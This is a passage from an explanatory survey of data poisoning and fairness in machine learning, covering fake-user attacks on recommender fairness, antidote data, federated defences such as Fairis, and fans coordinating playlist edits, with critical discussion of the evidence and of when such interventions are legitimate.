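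The method can still work when the guarantee doesn't apply. On COMPAS, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the adversary changed the recorded gender of 3.5% of people to make unfair classifiers look fair. On clean test data, an ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 67% and a fairness ratio of 0.80. The new method raised the ratio to 0.92 but lowered accuracy to 60%, while an older method had a ratio of 0.87 and an accuracy of 65%. Under a second attack, the new method had a ratio of 0.91 and an accuracy of 61%, while a rival had a ratio of 0.97 and an accuracy of 57%. Which result is better depends on how much accuracy an organisation will give up for fairness.

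The new method's advantage was clearer in a synthetic test that compared it with an older method designed for random mistakes in recorded group membership. Changing 5% of the records reduced the older method's accuracy from 100% to 80%, while the new method's accuracy stayed above 99%. Defences against random mistakes may therefore fail against an adversary who chooses which records to change.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

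A defence that discards unusual records may also discard real members of a small group. Methods that help small groups often give more weight to records that the model fits badly, which can include poison. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) warns in its subtitle that group robustness methods and poisoning defences "may be at odds". Some research on new attacks doesn't cover learners with fairness constraints. For example, Chan and Tong, whose attack works on decision trees, left models with fairness protections to future work.

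*Fairis*, the 2026 defence for collaborative learning mentioned earlier, limits the influence of each participant instead of inspecting records. Each bank, for example, reports the gap F between the true-positive rates of two groups, as a number from 0 to 1. The server combines the banks' models, giving each a weight proportional to

$$c - F,$$

where c is slightly above 1. Suppose two honest banks have gaps of 0.22 and a malicious one has a gap of 0.85. With c at 1.01, the malicious bank's weight is 9%, compared with 33% if all three counted equally. With c at 1.32, it is 18%.

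The paper proves that a participant's weight always falls as its reported gap rises, and that no participant's weight reaches zero, so the people in each bank's data are still represented to some degree. In a test on Taiwanese credit data, the attacker kept its accuracy within four percentage points of the honest participants'. *Fairis* reduced the attacker's weight by 41% to 54% compared with a rule that ignored dataset size.

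The method needs no clean data, but it does need most participants to be honest and even the malicious ones to report their own gaps truthfully. An attacker who reports a gap of zero gets the weight of a perfectly fair participant. *Fairis* leaves verifying the reports to future work. The guarantee also covers only the attacker's weight, so the shared model may still be unfair. If the honest banks in the example also had gaps of 0.85, the attacker would keep a third of the weight. *Fairis* names a comparison with FairTrade, an earlier method, as its most important missing experiment. In another team's test with one malicious participant, the gap was 0.049 under FairTrade and 0.442 under FairFed, the main competing method that *Fairis* does test.

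Some systems keep learning from the results of their own decisions, such as whether the borrowers they approved repay. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies an attacker who falsifies those results by a total amount C. The paper's method keeps its fairness guarantee under the attack, and the extra loss from worse decisions grows in proportion to C. The paper also proves that, for any method with the same guarantee, this loss grows at least that fast in the worst case.

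## Adding data to raise or lower unfairness in recommenders

A recommender can serve one group of users better than another. Researchers often measure this unfairness as the difference between the groups' average recommendation quality. With Q_i for the quality of user i's recommendations, and G₁ and G₂ for the groups,

$$\text{unfairness} = \left|\frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{i\in G_1} Q_i - \frac{1}{|G_2|}\sum_{i\in G_2} Q_i\right|.$$

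A common choice for Q is NDCG, a score for ranked lists. Each recommended item that the user later chose adds 1 to the total if it was ranked first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third, with less for lower ranks. Dividing this total by the total for a perfect list gives a score between 0 and 1. If a user later chose two films that the recommender had ranked first and third, the score is 1.5 / 1.63 = 0.92.

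An attacker can add users to widen the gap between groups, and someone who wants a fairer recommender can add users to narrow it.

### Fake users with a chosen gender

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, study an attacker who tries to make the gap between men and women as large as possible. Earlier attackers tried to do this to classifiers, or created such a gap while promoting films to one group. Wang and Ge suggest that a rival might do this to damage a platform's reputation or get it into legal trouble.

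The attacker can see some or all of the training data but not the model. Each fake profile consists of a list of items and a gender. The gender matters if the platform trains for fairness by adding a penalty for the difference between its training losses on men and women:

$$L + \lambda\,\left|L_{\text{men}} - L_{\text{women}}\right|.$$

Fake accounts labelled as women count towards the recommender's loss for women. If their choices are easy to predict, the platform may conclude that it serves women well and stop correcting for unfairness to real women. On MovieLens, 180 fake women would be 3% of the number of real users but more than 10% of the number of real women. None of the experiments isolates how much the choice of gender contributes to the attack's effect.

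Wang and Ge use reinforcement learning instead of a gradient on the data. A neural network builds each fake profile by picking items one at a time and then a gender. At intervals, the attacker retrains a surrogate factorisation model with the fairness penalty on the real and fake data. The resulting gap is the network's reward, and training makes the choices that led to large gaps more likely. Because the reward doesn't have to be differentiable, the attacker can use the quality of the actual ranked lists instead of a smooth approximation.

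The table shows the NDCG gap, multiplied by 100, for lists of 50 items. The attacker added 180 fake users to the 6,040 on MovieLens and 60 to the 587 on Last.fm, a music site. NCF is a neural recommender, and "fair" marks targets trained with the penalty. Wang and Ge also adapted two older attacks to the new goal: Tang and colleagues' promotion attack and Mehrabi and colleagues' attack on classifiers.

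| Dataset and target | No attack | Tang, adapted | Mehrabi, adapted | Wang and Ge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, NCF | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| MovieLens, LightGCN | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Last.fm, NCF | 0.20 | 3.04 | 1.59 | 2.21 |
| Last.fm, LightGCN | 2.15 | 2.72 | 1.88 | 4.02 |
| MovieLens, NCF, fair | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| MovieLens, LightGCN, fair | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
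| Last.fm, NCF, fair | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| Last.fm, LightGCN, fair | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 3.41 |

The MovieLens effects are tiny. The gap for NCF doubled, but only from 0.0009 to 0.0018 on NDCG's scale of 0 to 1. Recommendations improved for both groups after the attack, with the men's score rising from 0.0525 to 0.0561 and the women's from 0.0516 to 0.0543. These increases are three to four times the change in the gap. Wang and Ge report no repeated runs, error bars or significance tests, so the change in the gap could be due to chance.

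The formula also doesn't show which group has the higher score. When the attack raised the gap for fairness-trained NCF on MovieLens from 0.05 to 0.08, women had the higher NDCG both before and after.

The Last.fm results are harder to dismiss. Fairness training had almost closed LightGCN's gap between men and women, and the attack widened it to 3.41. The women's score fell from 23.87 to 17.67, more than twice the drop in the men's score, which fell from 23.74 to 21.08. However, the attacker also added much more data. The fake users amounted to 10% of the real ones and supplied about 14% as many interactions as the real training data, compared with under 4% on MovieLens. The averages also cover only 319 men and 220 women.

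Wang and Ge report that their attack increased the NDCG gap by an average of about 1,260% in recommenders trained for fairness, but the percentage is this large mainly because some starting gaps were as small as 0.05. In a separate test on NCF and Last.fm, the attack worked best with 20 fake users, a third of the number in the main experiment. Additional fake users may interfere with each other, or the results may vary from run to run.

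### Antidote users

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella, 2018) adapts Li and colleagues' attack on matrix factorisation to add "antidote" users whose ratings make the recommender less polarised or less unfair. The bilevel problem is the same as the attacker's, except that the objective is to reduce a harm R.

The gradient for antidote user f's rating of item j reuses the earlier formula for how one fake rating moves an item's vector:

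$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \tilde r_{fj}} = \left(\sum_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial \hat r_{ij}}\,u_i^\top\right)\left(\lambda I + S_j\right)^{-1}\tilde u_f.$$

The first bracket adds up how R changes with each real user's predicted rating of the item. The same program can reduce R by stepping down this slope or increase it by stepping up.

Rastegarpanah and colleagues define polarisation as the variance of an item's predicted ratings across users, averaged over all items. Suppose two users with factors of 1 and −1 rate an item +2 and −2, and the penalty λ is 1. The item's factor is 4/3, so the predictions are 1.33 and −1.33 and their variance is 1.78. An antidote user is then added who has the same factor as the user who likes the item, 1, but rates it −2. If the real users' factors stay fixed, the item's factor falls to (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.5 and the variance to 0.25. The recommender now predicts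 less disagreement between the two real users, although their own ratings haven't changed.

In a test with 1,000 MovieLens users and 1,000 films, adding ten artificial "antidote" users cut polarisation from 0.55 to 0.29. The typical error on known ratings rose only from 0.80 to 0.83 stars, but the top recommendation changed for 84% of users. Each antidote user rated every film, so together the ten supplied about 9% as many ratings as the real users did.

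Rastegarpanah and colleagues deliberately chose settings that produced a polarised model, so the platform in this test could have reduced polarisation more easily by changing them. With longer vectors and a larger ridge penalty, polarisation was only 0.2 and the validation error was slightly lower. Antidote data is therefore most useful to someone who can't change the recommender's settings.

They also tried to equalise accuracy, measuring unfairness as the variance of users' average squared errors. The gradient pushes towards better predictions for users with above-average error and worse ones for users with below-average error, so the method could lower this measure by giving worse recommendations to people the system serves well. In the experiment, however, overall accuracy improved. Adding 20 antidote users reduced the measure from 0.1087 to 0.0800 on ratings kept out of training.

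This result came from a shortcut that computes the gradient for a single antidote user, sets each of that user's ratings to the maximum or minimum according to the gradient's sign, and copies the user 20 times. Full optimisation never got below 0.0929 on the same test, perhaps because it fitted the training ratings too closely.

Another experiment used five antidote users to make accuracy more equal across film genres, reducing the variance of the genres' errors from 0.0088 to 0.0035. Predictions improved for every genre, most of all for documentaries and horror. Because the groups were genres rather than people, the result is little evidence of whether women or ethnic minorities would get better recommendations.

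*FairRoad* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measures unfairness between men and women. Fang and Liu also worked on the influence-function attack described earlier, but here the platform itself adds the artificial users, called antidote users, to reduce unfairness. "Value unfairness" is large when the recommender overrates items for one gender more than for the other. On Yelp, adding antidote users equal to 2% of the real ones lowered it from 0.126 to 0.102 stars with almost no change in overall error. Rastegarpanah and colleagues' method lowered it to 0.117, and adding a fairness penalty to training lowered it to 0.123.

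The budget capped antidote users at 2% of the number of real users, but each could rate 200 businesses, while the average real user had rated 25. The added ratings could therefore equal 16% of the real ones. The team also had to infer gender with an automated tool, which gave a result for only 1,316 of 6,931 users. Reducing one kind of unfairness can increase another. Antidote data designed to equalise men's and women's average predicted ratings raised value unfairness to 0.132.

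### Fans who edit their own playlists

Real users can coordinate without creating fake accounts. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who promote a little-known artist by each inserting one song into a playlist they already own. The recommender, a model that the streaming service Deezer has used, takes the start of a playlist and suggests the next songs. It learns which songs tend to follow which others, so the fans only have to decide where to insert the song.

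A small group that wants to promote a song does best by placing it right after the rarest song in each playlist. If the rare song appears in only three playlists, one insertion makes the promoted song follow it a third of the time. After a hit that appears in 10,000 playlists, a single insertion would make no difference. A larger group can instead put the song just before hits that many members' playlists share, so that their insertions add up in similar contexts. Both strategies exploit the fact that a recommender shows only the songs ranked above a cut-off.

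In a dataset of a million Spotify playlists, about 250 edited playlists (0.025%) were enough for the model to recommend the song for roughly 0.6% of test playlists. That is 25 times the song's share of the training data and 40 times the rate for an average song of equal frequency. Placing the song at random in about as many playlists had no effect. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner repeated their experiments five times. The results varied considerably, but the advantage over random placement was far larger than the variation.

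The fans need to know which songs are rare, but as outsiders they can't see the training data. When public play counts from 2024 were used to estimate which songs were rare in playlists from 2010–2017, a group with 0.1% of the playlists still got about half the full effect. The recommender's accuracy hardly changed, and the new song displaced recommendations of artists at every level of popularity.

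In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other users' feeds. Some campaigners ask people to engage with posts by marginalised authors that they believe the algorithm suppresses.

Fedorova and colleagues use the singular values introduced earlier to explain how this could help. Suppose the pattern of the majority's tastes has strength 10, the pattern of a minority's tastes has strength 4, and the recommender can learn only patterns stronger than 5. It then recommends popular items to everyone. If enough majority users engage with a niche item, they can raise the minority's pattern above 5, and minority users start to get recommendations they like. Too much engagement backfires, because the recommender starts to treat these majority users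 as members of the minority. In a simulation with Goodreads data, such a campaign improved recommendations for readers of the targeted niche books and barely affected overall accuracy, but it enlisted 80% of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers.

Campaigns can also strengthen or weaken each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of groups of up to 50 users each on MovieLens. Two groups promoting different films helped each other. When one group promoted its films and the other demoted different ones, each weakened the other's effect, even though the researchers had chosen groups with very different tastes.

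### Attack, repair and protest

An antidote user's ratings could be identical to an attacker's, so the ratings alone can't show whether adding them was legitimate.

A platform that adds antidote users has authority over the training set it changes, while Wang and Ge's attacker registers fake users on someone else's site. Rastegarpanah and colleagues point out that a third party could also supply antidote data. A third party that did so without the platform's permission would be acting as the attacker does, though with a better motive.

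Fans have a stronger claim to legitimacy because they edit only their own playlists. But an action isn't legitimate just because it comes from a genuine account. The Amazon reviewers described earlier were real customers, but sellers had paid them. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that one person with many playlists could use the fans' method for private gain, and that already popular artists could use it to widen their lead.

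Even if a platform permits antidote data, its users may not have consented to it. Antidote data that changes most people's top recommendation is a substantial intervention, and a platform that added it secretly would be steering people who had no chance to object. Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues (2018) describe the opposite problem in *POTs*, where a provider may profit from the harm and refuse to fix it. Their examples include navigation apps that can worsen congestion for all drivers. They argue that affected people should have tools that work without the provider's cooperation, and *Data Leverage* (2020) notes that such tools may borrow techniques from data poisoning. Karan and colleagues object to the words "attacker" and "defender" because those words imply that every deployed system deserves defending.

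That argument is persuasive when a provider ignores a serious harm, but it doesn't justify every intervention by people who feel wronged. Much depends on who is harmed. In the strongest Last.fm result, the attacker made recommendations worse for everyone and worst for women, who had no part in any dispute with the platform. The readers in the Goodreads simulation take on some of the burden themselves, by engaging with books they wouldn't otherwise have picked. The fans shift the burden to other artists. No artist loses much from one campaign, but a thousand campaigns would compete for the same places on the list, and the best-organised fans would probably win them.

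Defences against poisoning don't distinguish between these cases. A limit on each account's influence would weaken a fan campaign as well as a fraud. Fang and Liu's team wanted antidote users to resemble real ones so that the platform's fraud detector wouldn't delete them. But a platform could exempt users it had added itself, so this disguise would mainly help outsiders.

The platform can also decline to train on the protesters' data. For that situation, Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026), in *Test-Time Collective Action*, propose a method that is technically an evasion attack, and they tested it on image classifiers. Members of a group for which a classifier is less accurate make small changes to their own images before submitting them. This closed most of the accuracy gap without retraining.
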